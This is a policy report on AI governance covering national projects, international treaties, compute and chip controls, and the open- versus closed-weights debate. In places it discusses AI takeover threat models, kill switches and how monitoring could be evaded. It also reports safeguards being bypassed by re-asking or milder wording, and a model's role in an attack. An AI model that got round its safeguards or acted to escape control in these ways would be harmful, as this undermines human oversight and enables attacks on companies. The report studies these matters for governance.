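The board is the main restraint. Before each important stage, such as the start of training or the first internal use of a model, staff would have to convince a supermajority of its members that going ahead was safe. The scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb had no power to block it. The board's power would come from an act of Congress, which the project's directors could not repeal, so it would restrain them more firmly than a policy of their own.

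The board is meant to restrain misaligned AI, however, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration outside the report's scope. To limit the board's power, the design confines it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to others, so a model that would faithfully help a president stay in office illegally might pass every test. The report does call for a plan against an internal coup, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such a plan could stop a group of rogue employees, but it would be little use if the president led the coup or if the project's AI could already defeat the army.

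Hastings-Woodhouse expects the safety rules to delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to show that a much more capable model is safe. Leaders who had promised to beat China would then be tempted to ask Congress for exemptions.

Forethought's draft treaty would give other governments physical control over parts of the project. It follows the example of Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chip-making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could train very large models only with the project's approval. Other countries, including China, could join, and those that stayed out but followed the rules would receive some of the profits.

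The US would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The draft reserves another 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the last 23 per cent for sale. The US could take ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or whom it must not be loyal to, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

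The voting rules may protect the other members less than they seem to. Companies could buy part of the last 23 per cent, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and their shares were excluded from the total, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, just over two-thirds. The only remaining check on it would be the need for the founders' separate agreement, a requirement that appears in the plan's summary but not in the treaty text.

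The physical safeguards are stronger. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, half the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. A kill switch could stop either a misaligned model or a project that a would-be dictator had captured.

But a model has to be whole to run, and half the data centres would be on American soil. A US government that seized a working copy might disable the switches there and keep running the model. Forethought doubts that the US would accept the switches. The fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, which would leave the American share intact. The allies could also refuse to supply chip-making equipment, but chips already in the data centres would keep working.

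The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might be strong enough to refuse new terms. The plan's author tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

None of the three designs fully solves the problem of a project that no longer needs anyone else. The treaty comes closest because its safeguards do not depend entirely on one government's good faith, but they would have to work before the project became too powerful for them to constrain.

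### Centralization in late 2026

The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) puts the federal commitment at over $5 billion. Officials compared the programme's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), but the government has not combined AGI development into a single project. The programme's first round spread the work over 278 projects and 342 institutions, with universities leading most of the projects, and it gives nobody a monopoly on frontier models.

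The US government has chosen voluntary oversight of competing companies for frontier models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provided for government access to powerful models and told the Treasury and two security agencies to work with industry to find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026). In August the leading companies agreed to a framework for government review of their models. The government did not publish the framework, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy.

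On September 29, six companies signed a further voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

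Several companies therefore still compete, so the first of Hadshar and Davidson's mechanisms, the loss of rivals, has not taken effect. But ties between the companies and the government have grown closer. In June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

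Secrecy is already disputed. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the review framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Such access is much less than a national project would involve, but the public cannot judge how much less without seeing the terms.

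Winning the race for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI, is also official US policy, according to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. International cooperation has emphasized different goals from Forethought's treaty. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), for example, opens with productivity and industrial growth.

Outside government, people disagree about whether the state should go further. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policymakers. Adam Thierer opposes government control or ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, arguing that power is already too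 concentrated in private hands and that such a dangerous technology cannot be left to oligarchs.

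## Controls on chips and computing power

A government can restrain AI developers without owning them by controlling their supply of chips. Chips are easier to control than algorithms or model weights, which people can copy in minutes, because each chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

### Why compute can be governed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make compute a good target for regulation. Large training runs are detectable because they often need thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Suppliers can keep chips from a particular user, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models. Regulators can measure processing power and verify the figures. And a few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips.

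The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to fast memory. Three firms make that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that regulators could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, and could halt production in the worst case. The countries that host these companies therefore already have a good deal of power over everyone else's AI.

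Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Identifying the owner also doesn't show which building the chips are in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips. Watching the best-known developers wouldn't be enough either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used just 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

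### Who gains the power to refuse

Under export controls, a company needs a licence from its government before it can sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain foreign buyers. This gives officials the power to block sales to foreign buyers, who cannot vote them out.

A reporting threshold requires developers to tell a regulator about any training run that uses more than a set number of operations, but it does not let the regulator block the run. Some proposals also require advance approval, which gives the regulator a veto, or prohibit the largest runs outright. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that set such limits. The prohibitions begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range, so there is little agreement about where the danger starts.

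Chip tracking means keeping a register of where AI chips are and checking it through inspections. A government that holds the register knows where to send its police, so most of the power goes to the state where a data centre stands.

On-chip mechanisms could work without police. In one design, called offline licensing, the chip's built-in software would let it run only while it held a valid code, and the owner would have to obtain new codes from time to time. Other designs add a kill switch or limit how fast chips exchange data so that nobody can combine thousands of them for a large training run. Whoever issued the codes, whether the manufacturer, a government or an international body, could stop another country's AI from a distance. This would give a few people more direct power than the other tools would.

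Koopmanschap and Barten accept that monitoring might leave some doubt about what a chip is doing. Their last resort is to shut down the whole facility, which is dependable because all the chips would be in monitored buildings where an operator could cut the power from a single point. But keeping the chips in these buildings would also make them easier to seize.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

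These controls require a line between ordinary and dangerous computing, which regulators often set at a certain number of operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an older estimate of threefold. The second paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

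If a capability takes *C* operations to train today and training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, it will take *C*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table gives the results for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now, and shows how long the training would take on 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of compute, if each did 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

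| Years from now | Operations, sixfold gain | Time on 1,000 H100s | Operations, threefold gain | Time on 1,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0×10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 1.0×10²⁶ | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 1.3 years | 3.3×10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 80 days | 1.1×10²⁵ | 321 days |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 13 days | 3.7×10²⁴ | 107 days |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would stop covering this capability almost immediately. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would extend coverage by about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

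This is already a practical problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

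*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

McCandlish also said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude takes to train. This matters for the sixfold figure because Epoch AI estimates efficiency gains by working out how much of the improvement in models comes from extra training compute and how much from better software. If the models used less compute than outsiders assumed, software may account for more of the improvement, and thresholds may be going out of date faster than the table suggests.

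If regulators kept lowering the threshold, they would soon have to look for much smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Three years from now, at the sixfold rate, the chips in that container could train a model with the capability in the table within about four and a half months.

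More people would also come under the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a lower threshold required inspecting the smaller centres too, inspectors would have about 8 to 90 times as many sites to visit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

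The MIRI treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model from scratch. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

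The treaty would also ban research into better AI algorithms, so that the threshold would not have to fall further. Scher and colleagues think this would affect only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, whom governments would check on through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They regret having to propose the ban, but argue that without it, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if governments could.

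Compute controls therefore tend to expand. A government that began by regulating a dozen companies would have to let the controls lapse, monitor more and more people's computers, or restrict what researchers may study. This matters a lot when comparing controls with doing nothing, because the government may need much stronger powers in the fifth year than in the first.

### MIRI's four scenarios

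Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the treaty's general approach with the alternatives. They describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt. Countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They then use it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to go on safely.
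- US National Project. The US government races to build superintelligence and tries to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- Light-Touch. Companies continue to develop AI with little interference, much as they did in 2025.
- Threat of Sabotage. Countries keep one another's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far.

They rate each scenario on four risks. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

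| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are judgements. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour the Off Switch, rate it no better than Light-Touch on lock-in, though they rate it better on every other risk. They also write that central control of compute "poses a major risk of authoritarian control".

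Two scenarios with equal ratings could still differ greatly in how likely lock-in is if humans stay in charge. Suppose the ratings describe the overall chance of lock-in, which is 10 per cent in both scenarios, and the chance of an AI takeover is 80 per cent under Light-Touch and 10 per cent under the Off Switch. Among the futures in which humans stay in charge, lock-in would then happen in half of those under Light-Touch and a ninth of those under the Off Switch. Someone who thought takeover unlikely in both scenarios would find no such gap, and would see a halt as having large drawbacks without reducing the risk of tyranny.

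MIRI's later writing is more favourable to the Off Switch. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, which describes the world as of April 2026, calls the risk of authoritarian lock-in "relatively low" if countries build the switch together, and more severe if one country imposes a halt after winning a race. Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than their treaty would. They write that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

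That comparison holds only if one developer gains a runaway lead. But Barnett and Scher don't expect Light-Touch to last either way, because governments will want control of anything so important to national security. If Light-Touch would probably turn into a national project, which they rate High for lock-in, then its "Mid" rating understates the danger.

### A halt for everyone or a licence for a few

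A halt that binds everyone should concentrate less power than a rule that exempts a few licensed developers. An exemption lets those developers keep improving their models while the law holds everyone else back, so the gap grows every year. Under a universal halt, nobody moves further ahead, and developers below the limit can catch up to it. The enforcers would have inspectors, registers and perhaps the codes that keep chips running, but they would lack the far superior AI that would make a small group so hard to resist.

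This holds only while the rule also binds the enforcers. The treaty would let existing chips keep running in monitored facilities, so the countries with the most chips could restart training first if they broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might need little time to build superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories would greatly delay this, possibly by a decade or more, but it would also take away the AI services people already use.

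A universal halt might also lead to an exemption for a centralized project. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could lift the restrictions once certain conditions were met, including the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Barnett and Scher ask when such a project could safely continue during the halt. In either case, the project would inherit a working system for stopping everyone else from developing AI.

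Barnett and Scher give the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as examples of who might control the Off Switch. They list who should control it, and how to protect it from an illegitimate takeover, among about 400 open research questions. The draft treaty does name a governing body, an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Other powerful states might join later, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree to changes, so that the treaty can adapt quickly.

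Most of the world would live under rules that two governments could rewrite. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and the coalition might use stronger means to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. But neither superpower could rule through the treaty without the other's consent, and each would have good reason to watch for cheating. This would be a real check on a single dictator, but it would do little to protect a third country if the two superpowers agreed.

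Building the switch before deciding to use it would save time in an emergency, but it has the same weakness as the dormant surveillance system Bostrom discusses. A later government could use the switch to shut down its rivals' AI and leave its own running. Barnett and Scher suggest a treaty with the same obligations for every party. Such a treaty would make this move illegal and probably visible, but not impossible.

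### The US remote-access rule

Actual chip controls look more like the licence for a few. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Companies could get around these restrictions by renting chips in somebody else's data centre. A new rule meant to stop this took effect on November 19, 2026.

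Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

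"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power that BIS uses to classify chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s across all of an operator's linked data centres. That is far too few for a satellite to pick out, so the rule depends on exporters and data centres knowing their customers.

The objection to such controls is that they leave the most capable AI in one country and make everyone else ask that country's permission. The new rule gives this some support. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. If a Brazilian company and a qualifying American one wanted the same chips for neighbouring buildings, only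 the Brazilian company would need a licence from Washington.

A small number of officials make these decisions. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. It took effect on the day it was published, at the start of the 60-day public comment period. Earlier rules changed just as easily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system, and the new rule formally removes most of it. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, BIS stopped refusing by default to license exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to decide case by case. Applicants had to have the chips tested and give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

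Defenders of the controls can answer that giving China's government more compute would not spread power more widely in any useful sense. A ruling party that doesn't face competitive elections could use advanced AI against its own population and against other countries. The controls also don't put anyone in sole charge of AI within the US, because several American companies still compete with one another, and foreigners can still buy AI services from them.

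The reply is strongest for chips that would have gone to the Chinese state and weaker for Brazil or Malaysia, where the case for control rests on the risk of resale. The rule's effect is also fairly small, because earlier controls already covered direct sales and the new one mainly blocks renting. But it reduces the number of independent actors who could reach the frontier, and the American executive can tighten or relax it at will.

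The rule concentrates some power now, but its effect on the risk of AI takeover is much less certain. BIS justified the rule on national security grounds and did not mention misalignment. A longer American lead would help only if companies used it to slow down. Nobody has promised that they will, and official policy is to win the race.

### Dividing control of the chips

Designers could instead require several parties to agree before a chip runs. If a chip needs a licence signed by at least *k* of *n* key-holders, any *k* of them can keep it running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing to sign. For example, either of two key-holders can stop the chip if both must sign, but stopping it takes five refusals if five of nine must sign.

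Requiring many signatures (a high *k*) makes it hard for a small group to run a dangerous project and easy for outsiders to stop a project that a would-be dictator has captured. But it also lets one government extort concessions from others by threatening to shut down the AI that their hospitals or power companies use. A sensible scheme might require many signatures for large training runs and few for everyday uses, but the hardware would then have to distinguish the two.

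Barnett and Scher list hardware that requires signatures and protocols that involve several parties as research topics. They also point out that a country that buys chips with a shared switch has to be sure the manufacturer hasn't added a second, secret one. The same suspicion would apply to chips that report on their own activity.

Under mutual verification, each state tries to check the other without relying on the other's chips. It could send inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras and measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside the chips. It could also ask the owner to declare what a training run involved, then repeat some of the work and compare the results. These methods split the power to detect cheating between the states, though each would still physically control the data centres in its own territory.

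The evidence is much better for some parts of compute governance than for others. Researchers have traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner, and the satellite test worked for large sites. Cutting the power certainly stops a chip. On-chip methods are less mature. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that remote attestation, in which a chip sends a distant inspector proof of what it is running, was at an early stage. They thought owners could probably get round it if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, for example by not updating the chips' software, so they would start with inspectors who have constant physical access.

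In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still found proposals for tracking and monitoring chips unfinished. They left open whether measurements from outside the chip could cover every case, and did not examine how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. Satellite surveillance needs no cooperation from the country being watched. A single powerful state could therefore start enforcing chip controls with tools that already work, before the methods that would require it to share control are developed and its rivals agree to them.

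## Closed weights and restricted access to the strongest models

Chip controls limit who can train a strong model, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government that wants to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists must therefore also consider finished models. The usual proposal is that the developer keeps the weights secret and lets people use the model only through its own servers, where it can see what they do.

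### The nonproliferation case

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation in AI. This means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to terrorist groups and small pariah states. They draw an analogy with nuclear weapons, where the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China to secure weapons materials because none of them gained if terrorists got hold of any.

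Their plan has three layers:

- Compute security. Besides export licences and inspections, a chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.
- Information security. Developers would protect model weights and research ideas from thieves and from employees who want to leak them.
- Model safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and check customers' identities. A virologist with a good reason could then get help that an anonymous user could not.

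The third layer depends on the second, because safeguards work only while the developer holds the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. For other models, they want the technology to spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure, where software can go unpatched for decades.

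This plan would concentrate power much less than a centralized project would. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a government project that seeks a monopoly, and would rather make developers liable for harm than require them to apply for licences. They don't try to keep weights from a rival superpower, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also consider it less dangerous for China to steal a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction than for a company to publish it. But the plan would still let a few companies and governments decide who else may use the most dangerous capabilities.

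### Misuse by outsiders and takeover by AI

People who defend closed weights often merge the claim that closed weights limit misuse by outsiders with the claim that they make an AI takeover less likely. There is much more evidence for the first claim.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the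 nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The harm is also becoming more practical. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix appears in the public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

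Closed models are not reliably safe either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that this was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every one by using milder wording. Uren concludes that criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same without knowing the user's intent. The two developers had a chance to stop this hacker because their weights were closed, and they mostly missed it. They could still ban the account and tighten their checks, which nobody could do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

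The claim about takeover is harder to support. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Society might come to depend on AI too heavily to turn it off. Someone might deliberately release a capable agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. Automated AI research might also advance faster than developers' ability to control it. Keeping weights closed helps mainly with the second. Their example of that is ChaosGPT, an agent that achieved nothing after its user told it to cause harm.

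Automated research would take place inside the companies that hold the closed weights, as the Hugging Face incident did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya is partly right to consider the incident evidence against a "walled garden". Closed weights did not prevent the attack, but afterwards they let OpenAI quarantine the model mainly responsible for it.

Timing also weakens the claim about takeover. As long as the strongest models are closed, the first one able to take over would probably be closed too, so the danger would exist before any open model posed it. Releasing a similar model openly would then add a second danger, because thousands of people could run it where nobody could shut it down. However, outside researchers need weights for some kinds of safety research, as AISI acknowledges, so closing them could also slow progress on preventing misalignment.

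### The case for wide release

In 2023, when governments were first considering licences for AI models, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued against strict licensing and surveillance in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He wrote that these measures would probably fail or backfire, would concentrate power in unsustainable ways, and might undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. He wanted a balance between defending society and "empowering society to defend itself".

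Open models can now do much more harm than they could in 2023, which strengthens the case for restricting them. It also strengthens Howard's objection, because the more a model can do, the greater the advantage of the people who keep access when everyone else loses it.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the objection an economic basis. The title alludes to the resource curse, in which a government that lives off oil revenue has little need of its people's work and often neglects them. If AI did most of the work, companies and states everywhere would have less reason to invest in people. A measure that gave one group control of AI would then also give it control of the economy.

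In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine describe two ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Governments could lock down the AI companies and stop the technology from spreading, or they could build defences that make its spread less dangerous. Drago and Laine reject the lockdown because they think it is the most likely way to bring on the intelligence curse. They don't trust promises that the central authority would be benevolent or temporary, and they cite the Soviet Union, where a "dictatorship of the proletariat" that was supposed to wither away gave Stalin the means to rule by terror.

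Their alternative is to harden society against attack, spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions. Hardening would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, killing germs in the air with ultraviolet light, and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. They want governments to fund this on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They argue that people who value liberty should be especially keen to prevent a catastrophe, because governments tend to seize power after one. They expect that a small incident that looks like a malfunction would not change policy, but that a large attack would centralize power dramatically. The Hugging Face incident was closer to a malfunction, and the mostly voluntary American response fits the prediction so far.

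Drago and Laine also dispute that spreading AI makes takeover more likely. They argue that a misaligned system would find it harder to seize power if the rest of the world had capable AI of its own. They grant that if such a system could improve itself very quickly, other people's AI would soon be no match for it, and the priority would be to ensure that nobody ever built one. They think very fast self-improvement is unlikely, while Hendrycks and colleagues take it much more seriously, which explains a good deal of their disagreement.

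The weakness of the alternative is that hardening has to come before the dangerous models spread, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. When Drago and Laine wrote, the trend measured by METR suggested that AI was almost seven years away from reliably completing month-long software tasks. Progress since then has been much faster. Some of Drago and Laine's defences, such as DNA screening, could be in place fairly soon, but rewriting the world's old software would take longer.

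They do not favour spreading AI to everyone. They accept that denying AI to totalitarian states would reduce the concentration of power, which is also the usual argument for export controls on chips.

### How far behind open models are

Whether open release can spread power depends on how good the open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka took the best open model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Epoch AI and AISI have made similar comparisons.

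| Source and date | Ability measured | Open model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, 29 May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |

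The result depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its measure open models had been catching up on hacking. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

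The true gap may be larger, for two reasons. First, developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Second, all these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

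### Whether open models restrain the leaders

If open models stay about three months behind the best closed models and progress is steady, the lead is a modest advantage. A company with the best model can charge more for it, but customers who object to the price or the conditions can switch to an open model that is nearly as good.

The same three-month lag would matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A lag of 93 days would then equal about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Open models would be least able to restrain the leader when restraint mattered most.

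Giving everyone the same weights would not make people equal either, because running a model takes compute. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Someone with $460 could make ten attempts, while a company with its own data centres could make millions. Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have the chips to run a powerful model, but admit that suitable chips are still very expensive.

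Open models also depend partly on the closed ones they compete with. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. Dario Amodei believes this is how Chinese developers have come within a few months of the American frontier. If that is right, a leading developer that stopped offering its best model to the public would also stop competitors from distilling it, and the gap would grow. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

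So open release does little to stop a leader from pulling ahead, but it is much better at protecting everyone else from losing access. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the July attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. Governments can also force a company to take a closed model offline, which is not possible once people have the model on their own machines. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

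This protection and the main danger of open weights both exist because nobody can withdraw a released model. A would-be dictator can't take it away from the public, but a responsible developer can't take it from a terrorist either. A safeguard that let the developer remove only the terrorist's copy would give the developer some power over everyone else's copies.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, the US government seemed close to restricting open models. The State Department warned American companies about Chinese models on July 8, and congressional committees opened inquiries into firms that used them. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could sanction foreign models found to rely on theft from American companies. The newsletter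 The State of AI gives this sequence of events.

Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and its August version also lists Amazon and SpaceX. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

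The signatories argue that open weights encourage competition and keep the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the US government to avoid premature restrictions and not to treat all distillation as theft.

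Commercial interests explain some of the support. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter did not commit anyone to release their strongest models. The letter also describes organisations using frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones for the rest. That arrangement would still leave the most capable AI with a few companies, even with plenty of open models.

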